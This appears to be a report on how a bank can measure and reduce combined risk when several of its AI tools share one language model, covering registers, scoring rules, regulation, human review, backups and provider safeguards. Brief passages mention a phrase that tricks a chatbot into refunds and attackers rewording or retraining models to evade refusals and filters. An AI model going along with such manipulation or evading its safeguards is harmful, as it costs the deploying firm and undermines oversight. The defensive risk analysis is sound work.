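The model needs its own column, separate from the supplier. The screening tool also runs on Model A, but the bank buys it from the recruitment-software firm, so the bank's contracts link only three uses to the company behind the model. If those three failed together, the bank would lose €6 million, or €7 million if the screening tool failed too.

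Some suppliers refuse to say which model they use. The bank should record these models as "unknown" in the register and assume in its calculations that each is one it already depends on. If it did not know which model drafted its job advertisements, it would have to add €0.5 million to the possible joint loss.

Leaving out a use can distort the total more than scoring one slightly wrong. A bank can miss a use when a supplier adds an AI feature to software the bank already owns, or when a department buys a subscription without telling anyone. The bank can find many of these uses by checking invoices, network logs and suppliers' release notes.

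British supervisors have found such gaps. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025 (PRA, 2025). *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), the slides for those meetings, describes firms whose model inventories contradicted their own policies. For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium in complexity while the inventory lists some as low. The PRA warned that wrong or missing entries give a firm an incomplete view of its aggregate model risk, the combined risk from all its models.

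A register also goes out of date. The PRA thinks that checking a model every six months may not be often enough if the model keeps adjusting to new data, and it recommends tracking small changes that add up. The bank would therefore need to record every new version of Model A in the register, even when each owner considers the change too minor for a new assessment.

### Grouping uses by what they share

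A use can belong to several groups, so the bank should sort the register by each column in turn instead of assigning each use to one group. Sorting by model, for example, brings together the four uses that run on Model A.

If the bank grouped its uses only by model, it would miss risks from shared data. Fraud detection and the credit assistant run on different models, but both read the bank's transaction records. If a faulty software change corrupted those records, the bank could lose €8 million, more than the joint loss on Model A.

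The register should also record which use cases supply data to others. The document reader passes borrowers' income figures to the credit assistant. If the reader misreads a payslip, the credit assistant will work from the wrong income, whichever model the assistant uses.

Finally, the bank can group its use cases by the people they affect. A borrower may deal with the chatbot, the document reader, the credit assistant and fraud detection in the same month. If each system treats 1% of borrowers wrongly and the errors are independent, 3.9% of borrowers suffer at least one error. If the errors all fall on the same people, only 1% are affected, but each suffers four errors. Unlike competing lenders, the bank holds all the records, so it can compare them to find out how much the errors overlap.

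### Comparing the rules on one portfolio

The table applies six rules to the same register.

| Rule | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7.5 | The worst use |
| Highest score | 12 | Everything below the top |
| Number of uses above a limit of 10 | 1 | Uses just below the limit |
| Total score | 45 | Whether the points come from one bad use or many mild ones |
| Share of points on Model A | 64% | How much a joint failure would cost |
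| Joint loss on Model A | €7 million | How likely it is, and harm to people outside the bank |

The first four results would stay the same if the four uses on Model A ran on four different models, so the rules behind them cannot detect dependence on one model, however carefully the bank scores each use.

Each rule also rewards odd behaviour. If the bank launched four harmless uses with a score of 2 each, its average would fall from 7.5 to 5.3, although none of its existing uses had become safer. The highest score would stay at 12 even if every other use rose to 12 as well. OpenAI's first framework, which rated models by their worst category, had the same weakness. The count of uses above the limit would still be one if all four uses on Model A rose to exactly 10.

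The share of points on one model is at least a relevant measure, but it depends on how finely the bank divides its uses. If the bank registered the credit assistant as two uses, one for scoring and one for drafting recommendations, and gave each a 9, Model A's share would rise from 64% to 70% even though only the paperwork had changed.

The bank can still sensibly use the highest score to decide which use to examine first, but presenting that score as the risk of the whole portfolio is misleading.

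### Why adding the scores is unsound

These scores, like the levels the bank used for its screening tool alone, are based on ranks, which show the order of the risks but not their size. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a grid of likelihood and severity can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

This happens easily with wide categories. Suppose likelihood level 2 covers probabilities of 1% to 10%, likelihood level 3 covers 10% to 30%, and severity level 3 covers losses of €1 million to €10 million.

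- A 9% chance of losing €9 million scores 2 × 3 = 6. The expected loss is €810,000.
- An 11% chance of losing €1.1 million scores 3 × 3 = 9. The expected loss is €121,000.

The second risk has the higher score, although its expected loss is almost seven times smaller. Cox also showed that when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on such a grid can be worse than random ones. The bank's use cases fit that pattern, since its chatbot makes frequent small errors and its credit assistant makes rarer but serious ones.

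Adding scores can also make unequal risks look equal. The chatbot and the screening tool together have 12 points, as many as fraud detection has alone. But a failure of both would cost the bank €2 million, while a failure of fraud detection would cost it €5 million. The points could be added only if a score of 12 always meant twice as much risk as a score of 6, and the scales do not ensure that.

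Even Model A's 64% share depends on the choice of scale. Squaring every score would keep the six uses in the same order but lower that share to 58%. The bank would do better to report that four of its six uses run on Model A, which is true on any scale.

### Estimating the cost of a joint failure

Euros can be added, so the bank can estimate what happens if Model A fails in all four uses:

€1m + €1m + €2m + €3m = €7 million

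That is more than the bank would lose from any single use, including fraud detection. The figure appears on none of the six assessment forms, although each form is correct for the use it covers.

The expected loss would also miss the problem, because it is the same whether or not the uses share a model. To isolate the effect of sharing a model, suppose that each use has a 2% chance of serious failure in a year, and ignore the shared transaction records. The expected loss is then 2% of €12.5 million, or €250,000 a year. If all six uses fail independently, the chance of losing more than €5 million in a year is about 0.2%. If half the risk of the four uses on Model A comes from the model itself, that chance is about 1.1%. The difference would matter to a bank that could comfortably absorb a loss of €5 million but not €7 million.

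Adding the separate estimates may overstate or understate the combined loss. The document reader and the credit assistant would delay some of the same loans, so their estimates may count the same loss twice. But customers whom the chatbot failed to help would phone staff who were already reading loan papers by hand, which could make the combined loss larger than the sum.

The owners of the four uses can find such effects by working through one written scenario together. The scenario should specify what fails, for how long, and when somebody notices. A two-day outage of Model A might cost the bank only €1 million, while a new version that misreads certain documents for three months could cause the full €7 million loss.

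Owners who work separately tend to assume that help will be available. If each of the four fallback plans needs 15 people from the same trained team of 20, every plan looks realistic alone, but together they need 60 people. To test the technical side, the bank can also run the test cases for all four tools on a new model version on the same day and compare which ones fail.

### Average and worst case in published test data

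The choice of rule also changes results in real data. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks under the four risks that the Code of Practice names. Its public dashboard scores each model from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean safer behaviour.

Models may have learned the published questions during training, so the researchers left the original versions out of the final scores. They instead used four variations of each question, which changed the wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. They also placed the request in a simulated workplace with instructions, documents and earlier messages.

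Users can combine the results in two ways. The average gives the four variations together the same weight as the workplace scenario. The worst case takes the lowest score for each item and averages those scores across items. If each response scores either 0 or 100, a model that responds safely to three of the four variations and in the scenario has an average of 87.5 for that item and a worst-case score of 0.

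Using the worst case instead of the average lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points and changed the order in the middle of the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 50. GPT-5.6 Sol fell just behind GPT-oss-120b. The top three and bottom five models kept their places.

Part of the drop would occur even if no version was harder than the others. A model that responded safely 90% of the time, at random, would pass all five versions of an item only 59% of the time (0.9^5), so its worst-case score would be about 31 points lower. The rewriting may also have changed what some questions tested. A human rater found that 83% of sampled rewrites tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. The difference between Llama and Gemma is more informative than the size of either drop, because both models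 faced the same conditions.

A slider on the dashboard combines a model's safety score *s* with a measure of its capability *c*, using a weight *w* that the user chooses:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

In an invented example, one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 70, while another has 70 and 30. If capability has no weight, the first model ranks higher. If capability counts against a model with a weight of one half, the first scores 52 and the second 70. A firm that combines likelihood, severity and number of people affected into one index makes a similar choice of weights, usually without a slider that lets readers see its effect.

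Emmerson and colleagues present the dashboard as a summary of evidence. It does not certify that a model is safe or complies with the law. Even the worst-case score does not measure joint failure. The score could show a bank that Model A has weak points, but not how many of the bank's tools they affect.

### Setting limits and reporting to the board

A limit on individual scores would flag only fraud detection. The bank therefore also needs a limit on the loss from any one shared cause. If it set that limit at €6 million, the losses from Model A and from the transaction records would each exceed it. A separate limit could, for example, require a board decision if one fault could wrongly affect more than 500 people before anyone noticed.

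The bank should choose these numbers before it calculates its own position. The PRA similarly recommends that firms express their risk appetite before they deploy AI models. Someone other than the owners should also check the loss estimates.

A useful board report lists the largest shared causes of loss, with the joint losses and the number of people affected for each. It also lists changes since the previous report, use cases whose underlying model is unknown, and the rule used to calculate each total. Directors cannot tell from an average alone whether it covers six independent tools or one model used in four places.

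Readers can misjudge even a clear number. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers about the dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported, but a bank could reasonably list the main omissions beside each total instead of in an appendix.

### What bank supervisors mean by aggregate risk

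Banks have combined the risks of their statistical models for years. On 17 April 2026, the US banking agencies replaced the best-known American guidance, SR 11-7 of 2011, with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), calls it sound practice to assess model risk both individually and in aggregate. Aggregate risk includes "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies" and anything else that could affect several models at once. An effective model inventory should contain enough information to manage both individual and aggregate risk.

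The guidance describes the bank's problem well, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It would cover the bank's fraud detection, if that is an ordinary statistical model, but not the four uses that run on Model A. It also sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. For tools outside its scope, a bank is supposed to determine the controls through its own risk management.

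In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, addressed generative and agentic AI in a framework for examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and states that the framework does not imply a requirement to aggregate AI risk. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks.

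The American guidance that explains aggregation thus leaves out generative AI, and the framework that covers generative AI does not require aggregation. One argument for the OCC's approach is that AI failures cause credit, operational and compliance losses that banks already measure, so a separate AI total could count them twice. But if the four losses from Model A go into three different risk reports, nobody may notice their common cause. A bank can avoid both problems by keeping the losses in their usual categories and labelling each one with the model involved.

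According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned in April to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

In Britain, the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) covers all types of model, including AI, but applies only to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. At its 2025 meetings, the PRA warned that models with low materiality or complexity individually can rate higher together if a firm uses the same AI techniques in many countries or portfolios. Model A is a similar case, but the PRA gave no formula for the higher rating.

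SS1/23 remains in force. Lagan reports in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that in April 2026 the PRA extended its use to the models these banks use for stress tests. In a letter to ministers that month, Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, said they intended to build on the principles during the year. Most firms at the Bank's roundtables had not yet seen a need for detailed rules on AI.

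### Registers of suppliers and stress tests

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to keep a register of all their contracts for digital services from outside suppliers. Article 29 also requires a firm to assess concentration risk before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function. It must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the firm would have several contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones.

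A hosted language model would normally count as such a service, so the bank may already have part of its AI register. But one contract with the model company may cover the chatbot, the document reader and the credit assistant, which would then share an entry in the DORA register. The bank's own fraud model needs no entry. DORA's standard templates require subcontractors to be listed only if they underpin critical or important functions. Hiring is unlikely to be one, so the link between the screening tool and Model A could go unrecorded.

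Banks also have a long-standing rule for borrowers that could fail together. If trouble at one company would probably cause trouble at another, EU law treats the two as a single client, and a bank's exposure to that client may not normally exceed 25% of its core capital. The bank can apply the same reasoning to its tools by treating the uses that run on Model A as one exposure with one limit.

Stress tests add a scenario. A bank might assume a severe recession and calculate the losses on all its loans together, instead of adding up separate forecasts. A reverse stress test starts with an unacceptable result and works back to its possible causes. Suppose the bank could not absorb a €10 million loss. Losing Model A and fraud detection together would cost €12 million, so the bank should ask what could stop both. They rely on different models and suppliers, but they might run in the same data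 centre, which the register above does not record.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

A bank with a new language model has no history comparable to the thousands of loans and several recessions that credit risk teams can study. As with the forty uses, a few years without a joint failure would prove little, and the model would probably have changed several times by then. The bank should therefore report the size of the joint loss separately from its probability, and treat any precise figure for that probability with suspicion.

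Financial methods also measure the wrong losses for some purposes. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a rejected applicant's loss counts only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business. This understates the harm from the screening tool, which could cost the bank €1 million but also keep many applicants from getting a job, and most of those applicants would never learn why.

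The bank can put a second column beside the euros:

| Shared cause | Loss to the bank | People wrongly treated before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | €7 million | 900 |
| Transaction records | €8 million | 300 |

These invented figures reverse the order. Money is a poor measure of harm to rights, and the capital a bank holds against its own losses does not help an applicant who has suffered discrimination. The bank should therefore keep the columns separate and set a limit for each.

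### What firms are known to do

The best recent figures come from a British survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, as Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*, adds these results:

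- Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.
- 24% of firms say they understand their third-party systems in depth.
- 81% rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances.
- 80% have deployed AI agents, but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy.

About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported. In the 2024 survey, the top three suppliers had 73% of reported cloud relationships, 44% of model relationships and 33% of data relationships, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. The cloud categories may not match exactly, so the rise from 73% to 79% is only a rough sign of growing concentration.

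In 2024, 84% of the British firms surveyed had a person accountable for AI, and more than half had at least nine governance measures (Lewis Silkin, 2024). A firm with these measures can still assess each use of AI separately.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, 凤凰网 reports, and this limit applies across uses. A firm can impose such a ban without scoring risks or estimating losses. The ban reduces the harm that several trading agents could do together, but it does not reduce the firm's dependence on a shared model in its other work. EY's three tracks determine how closely the firm examines each use, but the published account of them does not describe a measure of total risk across uses.

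Annual reports are another source, since US public companies must tell investors about their most significant risks. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

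The researchers also closely read 444 statements from 50 companies. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many statements were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about them. For 2024, the average company wrote fewer than three distinct sentences on AI risk, which leaves little room to explain how four tools depend on one model. But the filings concern risks to the company and its investors, so a firm might combine its risks carefully and never publish the method.

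The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) met heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies in October 2025 and reported gaps in how these firms classified, listed, monitored and validated AI models. Oliver Wyman sells help with such problems, but its account agrees with what the PRA found in firms' inventories that month.

There appears to be no published count of firms that combine risk across their AI uses. The British figures suggest that the number is small, since a firm that relies on its suppliers' assurances may not know which models its tools share. This inference is uncertain because a firm can know a model's name without understanding the system in depth. An auditor can check a particular firm more directly by naming one model and asking for every use that depends on it, the combined loss if the model fails, and when the board last saw that figure.

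## Choosing measures for one use, for many uses and for the model

If Model A failed, the bank could lose €7 million across four uses, and most measures that improve a single use's score barely change that figure. A loan officer who checks every recommendation makes the credit assistant safer but cannot help when the chatbot stops responding. To reduce failures that affect several uses at once, the bank has to change what those uses share, though only the model company can make some changes.

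### Measures for a single use

| Measure | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Sign that it is not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Errors on tasks nobody has tested, such as ranking applicants for management posts | Staff do the excluded tasks by hand | Logs contain requests outside the scope |
| Human review | Wrong outputs that a person can recognise | Staff time and slower decisions | Reviewers miss errors that the bank has planted as a test |
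| Limits on actions | Large or irreversible damage from one error or attack | More requests wait for staff | Total damage grows although every action stays within its limit |
| Manual fallback | Loss of service while the tool is down | Training and spare staff | Staff fall behind in a rehearsal |

A limit on each action does not limit the total. Suppose the bank's chatbot may refund card fees of up to €50 without approval. If a phrase that tricks it spreads online and 10,000 customers use it to get €50 each, the bank loses €500,000 even though no refund exceeds the limit. A daily ceiling of €5,000 on total refunds would stop them after the first hundred each day.

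A manual fallback needs staff who can still do the work. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews mixed evidence on whether AI erodes skill. In one study, students who had practised mathematics with a chatbot that gave complete solutions did worse once they lost access to it. In the paper's own hospital experiments, novices who first worked with an AI that marked the relevant features of a scan later did better on their own. A credit assistant that shows the figures behind its recommendation may therefore preserve skill better than one that gives only a verdict. The bank can check this by having each loan officer decide a few applications a month unaided.

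### How well people catch AI errors

The main weakness of human review is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in hiring. In the study, 528 people chose three of five applicants for interview, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's applicants up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed the AI even though they thought its advice was poor.

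The applicants had similar qualifications, so a reviewer who followed the biased AI made no obvious mistake in any single case. The same would be true of a recruiter using the bank's screening tool. The bank's test with pairs of CVs would reveal the bias, but reading each application more carefully would not.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so these readers had regular reminders that the tool made mistakes. Bank reviewers may see far fewer errors, and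 American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that attention fades when people check output every day and find nothing wrong.

Small details of the task also affect whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra effort. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers reviewed marks and were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh one if they believed an AI had given it. If a loan officer can agree with one click but has to write an explanation to disagree, the software encourages agreement.

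Other studies are more encouraging. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026) had 66 law students check debt cases against a list of legal requirements. Half of the case reviews came from students with an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages from the court file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than those without it. They caught most, but not all, of the assistant's wrong recommendations, and on six of the seven requirements they were more accurate than the assistant alone.

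Lending provides two more examples. *Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, an American platform that randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. The reviewers set higher interest rates, and their changes predicted later defaults better than the algorithm's estimate alone. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question the AI's advice.

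Much of the difference between these results may come from how hard the AI's output was to check. The law students could compare a date in a quotation with a date in the file, while the radiologists had to judge an ambiguous image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also finds that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. The bank's credit assistant should therefore show the payslip next to the income it has read, so that a loan officer can check the figure in seconds. A statement that the borrower "appears unreliable" is harder to check.

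### Checking the reviewers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the AI's, and that they give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. It also recommends giving reviewers a manageable workload and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with the AI. Judging each case independently first takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, so the bank might require it only for a random tenth of loan applications.

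The rate at which officers agree with the tool is a poor measure of how well they review its recommendations. If officers accept 98% of recommendations, the tool may be excellent or the officers may have stopped reading. The bank can find out which by planting errors. Suppose it mixes 100 files with known errors into a quarter's work and the officers catch 60. They catch about 60% of such errors, with a margin of ten percentage points. If the credit assistant makes 300 similar mistakes a year, the officers miss about 120. The bank must remove the planted files before they affect any real borrower.

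### Why reviewers miss the same errors

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, 16% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 40% still get through.

He and colleagues measured this overlap among 336 medical novices who each classified 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. All attended the same kind of lecture and then a workshop on ten cases. Some saw AI annotations in the workshop, some had AI help while classifying the scans, some had both and some had neither. The researchers then grouped the novices' answers into committees of three, which decided by majority vote.

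| AI help | One person correct | Committee correct | Committee correct if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During the task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

AI in training made individuals more accurate but widened the gap between the last two columns from 5.1 to 6.4 points, probably because everyone learned the same idea of what to look for. AI help during the task narrowed the gap to 2.3 points, so using the same tool does not always lead people to make the same mistakes.

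The AI in this experiment was right about 25 of the 30 scans, more than most of the novices. When it was wrong, those who had its help still agreed with it about a third of the time. A less accurate tool, or more trusting users, could produce a worse result. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), for AI to make a crowd's errors alike, the models must share biases and people must adopt those biases. If both conditions hold, a hundred people who consult a handful of models provide little more variety than the models do.

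At the bank, recruiters who all learned from the screening tool's examples of strong applications may overlook the same applicants with unusual careers. A second reviewer would be useful if they had trained on other cases and did not see the tool's ranking. That may not be enough for hard cases, because the novices who worked without AI also made many of the same errors as each other.

### Backup models and the faults they add

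A backup model takes over when Model A stops responding. If a two-day outage would cost the bank €1 million, a backup that starts within a few hours might reduce the loss to €0.2 million. The backup would not help if a new version of Model A misread documents for three months, because nobody would know to switch.

An untested backup may fail when the bank needs it, because the bank's engineers wrote their instructions for Model A and another model may respond to them differently. Each month, the bank can run a sample of real cases through both models and compare the errors. It should also ask whether the backup's supplier guarantees capacity, since Model A's other customers may switch to the same backup on the same day. For the credit assistant, the bank should include the backup in the original conformity assessment, because under Article 3(23) a change foreseen in that assessment is not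 a substantial modification.

The bank could instead move some uses to Model B permanently, which would reduce its dependence on one supplier. It should move the document reader and the credit assistant together, because the assistant gets its income figures from the reader. A fault in Model A would then cost €2 million, and a fault in Model B, which already drafts job advertisements, would cost €5.5 million. Both losses are below the bank's €6 million limit for a shared cause.

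As with the forty uses, less sharing makes the largest losses rarer without reducing the average loss. Suppose each model has a 1% chance a year of a serious fault that affects every use on it. For the four uses now on Model A, the expected loss is:

- All on Model A: 1% × €7m = €70,000
- Split between two models: 1% × €2m + 1% × €5m = €70,000

If Model B were twice as likely to have such a fault, the expected loss after the split would rise to €120,000. The models may also share faults. If there is a 0.3% chance that both fail in the same year, the split lowers the chance of losing at least €7 million from 1% to 0.3%. If the models failed independently, that chance would fall to 0.01%. With the 0.3% chance of joint failure, the split also raises the chance that a model fault affects at least one of the four uses from 1% to 1.7%.

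The bank should not choose a backup by benchmark scores alone, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and Kim and colleagues both report that more capable models tend to make more similar errors.

A second model can also bring a bias of its own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that language models favour CVs they wrote themselves over those written by people or other models. The bias against human-written CVs ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. If the bank averaged the rankings of two models, each would favour applicants who had used it to write their CVs, and both would mark down people who wrote their own.

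A second model that checks the first needs something to check against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewing model from another company shares fewer errors with the model that wrote the software, but without a written specification it can only compare code with code. The bank could give its checking model the written lending rules and employer-confirmed income figures. If the checking model receives only the first model's summary, it will miss whatever the summary left out.

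### Staggered updates and a way to stop

To stagger updates, the bank asks the model company for a fixed version of Model A and moves its uses to the new version one at a time. Suppose the document reader moves first and the others wait a month. If the new version misreads payslips and staff notice within that month, the reader and the credit assistant that depends on it suffer a third of their three-month losses:

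(€2m + €3m) / 3 ≈ €1.7 million

The loss would have been €7 million if all four uses had changed at once. The order of the changes also matters, because the chatbot does not read payslips and might have run for a month without revealing the fault if it had changed first.

The old version may lack a security fix, and the model company will eventually withdraw it, so waiting has risks and can't continue indefinitely. The recruitment-software firm decides which version the screening tool uses, so the bank needs the firm's agreement. If the AI register shows that two uses changed version on the same day, the measure is not working.

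The bank also needs a way to stop all uses of a model at once. The simplest is to send every request through one internal gateway that a duty manager can close without first finding the owners of all four uses. Stopping all four for two days would cost €1 million, as much as an outage. If a fault would otherwise continue for three months and cost €7 million, stopping saves money on average as long as the alarm is right more than one time in seven. This calculation leaves out the harm to people whom the bank would otherwise treat wrongly, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence.

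The gateway adds a shared point of failure, since its breakdown would cut off every model behind it. It also cannot stop the screening tool, because that tool reaches Model A through the recruitment-software firm. A yearly rehearsal would reveal such gaps. The OECD guidance recommends contingency plans for failures and procedures for phasing out AI systems without creating new risks.

### Which measures help the bank

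The table applies the measures to the same two scenarios, a two-day outage and a faulty version that runs for three months. The scores and losses are invented.

| Measure | Change in single scores | Outage of Model A (€1m without the measure) | Faulty version of Model A (€7m without the measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers review every loan recommendation | Credit assistant 9 → 6 | €1m | €6m, if they catch a third of the assistant's errors |
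| Chatbot loses the power to make refunds | Chatbot 6 → 4 | €1m | €6.5m |
| Tested backup model | Little or none | €0.2m | €7m |
| Staggered updates | Little or none | €1m | €1.7m |
| Reader and credit assistant move to Model B | Little or none | €0.3m | €2m, but €5.5m if Model B has the fault |
| Way to stop all uses | Little or none | €1m | Depends on how soon staff notice |

If the bank funded measures by how much they improved scores, it would choose those in the first two rows and still face nearly the whole joint loss. Those measures are still worth having because they protect customers from ordinary errors, which occur far more often than a joint failure.

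None of the six measures protects the bank from corrupted transaction records, which could cost it €8 million through the fraud detection system and the credit assistant. The bank needs a check on the data itself, such as comparing daily totals with the accounts before either system reads the records.

### Safeguards in the model

The model provider can correct a fault for every customer at once. Commitment 5 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to put in place safeguards that are appropriate to the risk and robust against attempts to get around them. Samwald and colleagues give examples of such safeguards and leave the choice to the provider.

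A provider can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This takes a lot of work and may also remove useful knowledge, such as the biology that vaccine researchers need. If tests show that the model can still do the dangerous task, the filtering has failed. A provider can also train the model to refuse certain requests. This may make it refuse harmless requests too, and attackers may get around the refusals by rewording a question or training the model further.

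Filters on inputs and outputs catch some of what the model itself lets through. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 seek help with a serious attack. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would block 95 attack requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The provider sees complaints about the blocked harmless requests but may hear nothing about the five attack requests that got through, so it has to test the filter with its own attacks. Otherwise a failure can last for months, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers did.

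Staged access limits the damage from a fault that nobody has found yet. The provider first gives access to a small group of users, watches what happens and then admits more. With vetted access, the provider checks who the users are and can give a hospital's security team abilities that it withholds from the public. Both measures delay legitimate customers. A rise in misuse by approved accounts would show that the vetting is too weak.

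A change to these safeguards can also affect all the bank's tools on the same day. A stricter fraud filter might stop the chatbot from explaining how to recognise a scam, and might make the document reader reject bank statements that mention a scam. The bank should therefore treat a change in the provider's filters as a new version of the model and repeat its tests.

### Rules for customers

Providers also restrict how customers may use their models. In late 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit without human review. Anthropic's policy required review by a qualified professional, and disclosure that AI was involved, for consumer-facing uses in areas such as law, finance and employment. These requirements did not apply to dealings between businesses, so they might not have covered a recruitment tool that one firm sold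 to another.

A provider can enforce a ban on malware partly from its own logs, because the request and the answer show the breach. It can hardly use those logs to check whether a bank follows a rule on human review, because it does not see what the bank does with the model's recommendations. The Code lists collecting information about breaches of use restrictions as one possible monitoring method, but it does not require providers to audit their customers.

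A provider that requires only "human review" may get the kind Wilson and colleagues observed, in which people mostly followed the AI. The provider could ask for evidence, such as the results of the bank's planted-error test, but each additional demand may drive customers to a less strict competitor.

### What experts expected to work

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that model providers could take. The experts rated each measure against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The table lists the eight measures the study recommends as priorities, with the lowest and highest shares of agreement across the four risks.

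| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of the provider's testing | 63–83% |
| Third-party audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees and similar governance | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development | 51–78% |
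| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Identity checks on customers had the most doubters, at 9%.

The ratings are opinions about ideal versions of the measures, because Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that firms carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. They did not ask about cost. They invited 303 people and received 76 answers, so a difference of a few percentage points between two measures means little. Only 8% of those who completed the survey worked in industry.

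Events since the survey have tested some of these measures under less ideal conditions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports support the case for outside assessment, because METR found weaknesses in the company's arguments even where it agreed with the conclusion. Voluntary incident reporting has worked less well. The AI Office considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about their 2026 incidents insufficient. These cases do not show how much any measure reduces harm, but the data on incident rates and costs that Uuk and colleagues call for would come closer to doing so.

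Deployers have less guidance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents, including the survey by Uuk and colleagues. Most of the documents focus on organisations that develop or deploy the most advanced systems, and many of the measures are not linked to a specific risk. A bank that copied such a list could adopt dozens of measures without reducing its dependence on Model A.

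### Why so little information is shared

Suppose the bank finds that the screening tool misreads foreign diplomas. It tells the recruitment-software firm, which must decide whether the fault lies in its own software or in Model A. If the firm suspects the model, it can tell the model company, which may then find the same fault in other customers' tools. If anyone in this chain treats the problem as local, the bank's credit assistant and forty other employers' tools may keep running with the same fault.

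A contract can make the chain more reliable. The bank could require the recruitment-software firm to:

- name the underlying model and give 30 days' notice of a new version
- keep the old version available during that time
- report known faults within three days, including faults that other customers found
- pass the bank's own reports on to the model company and send back the reply

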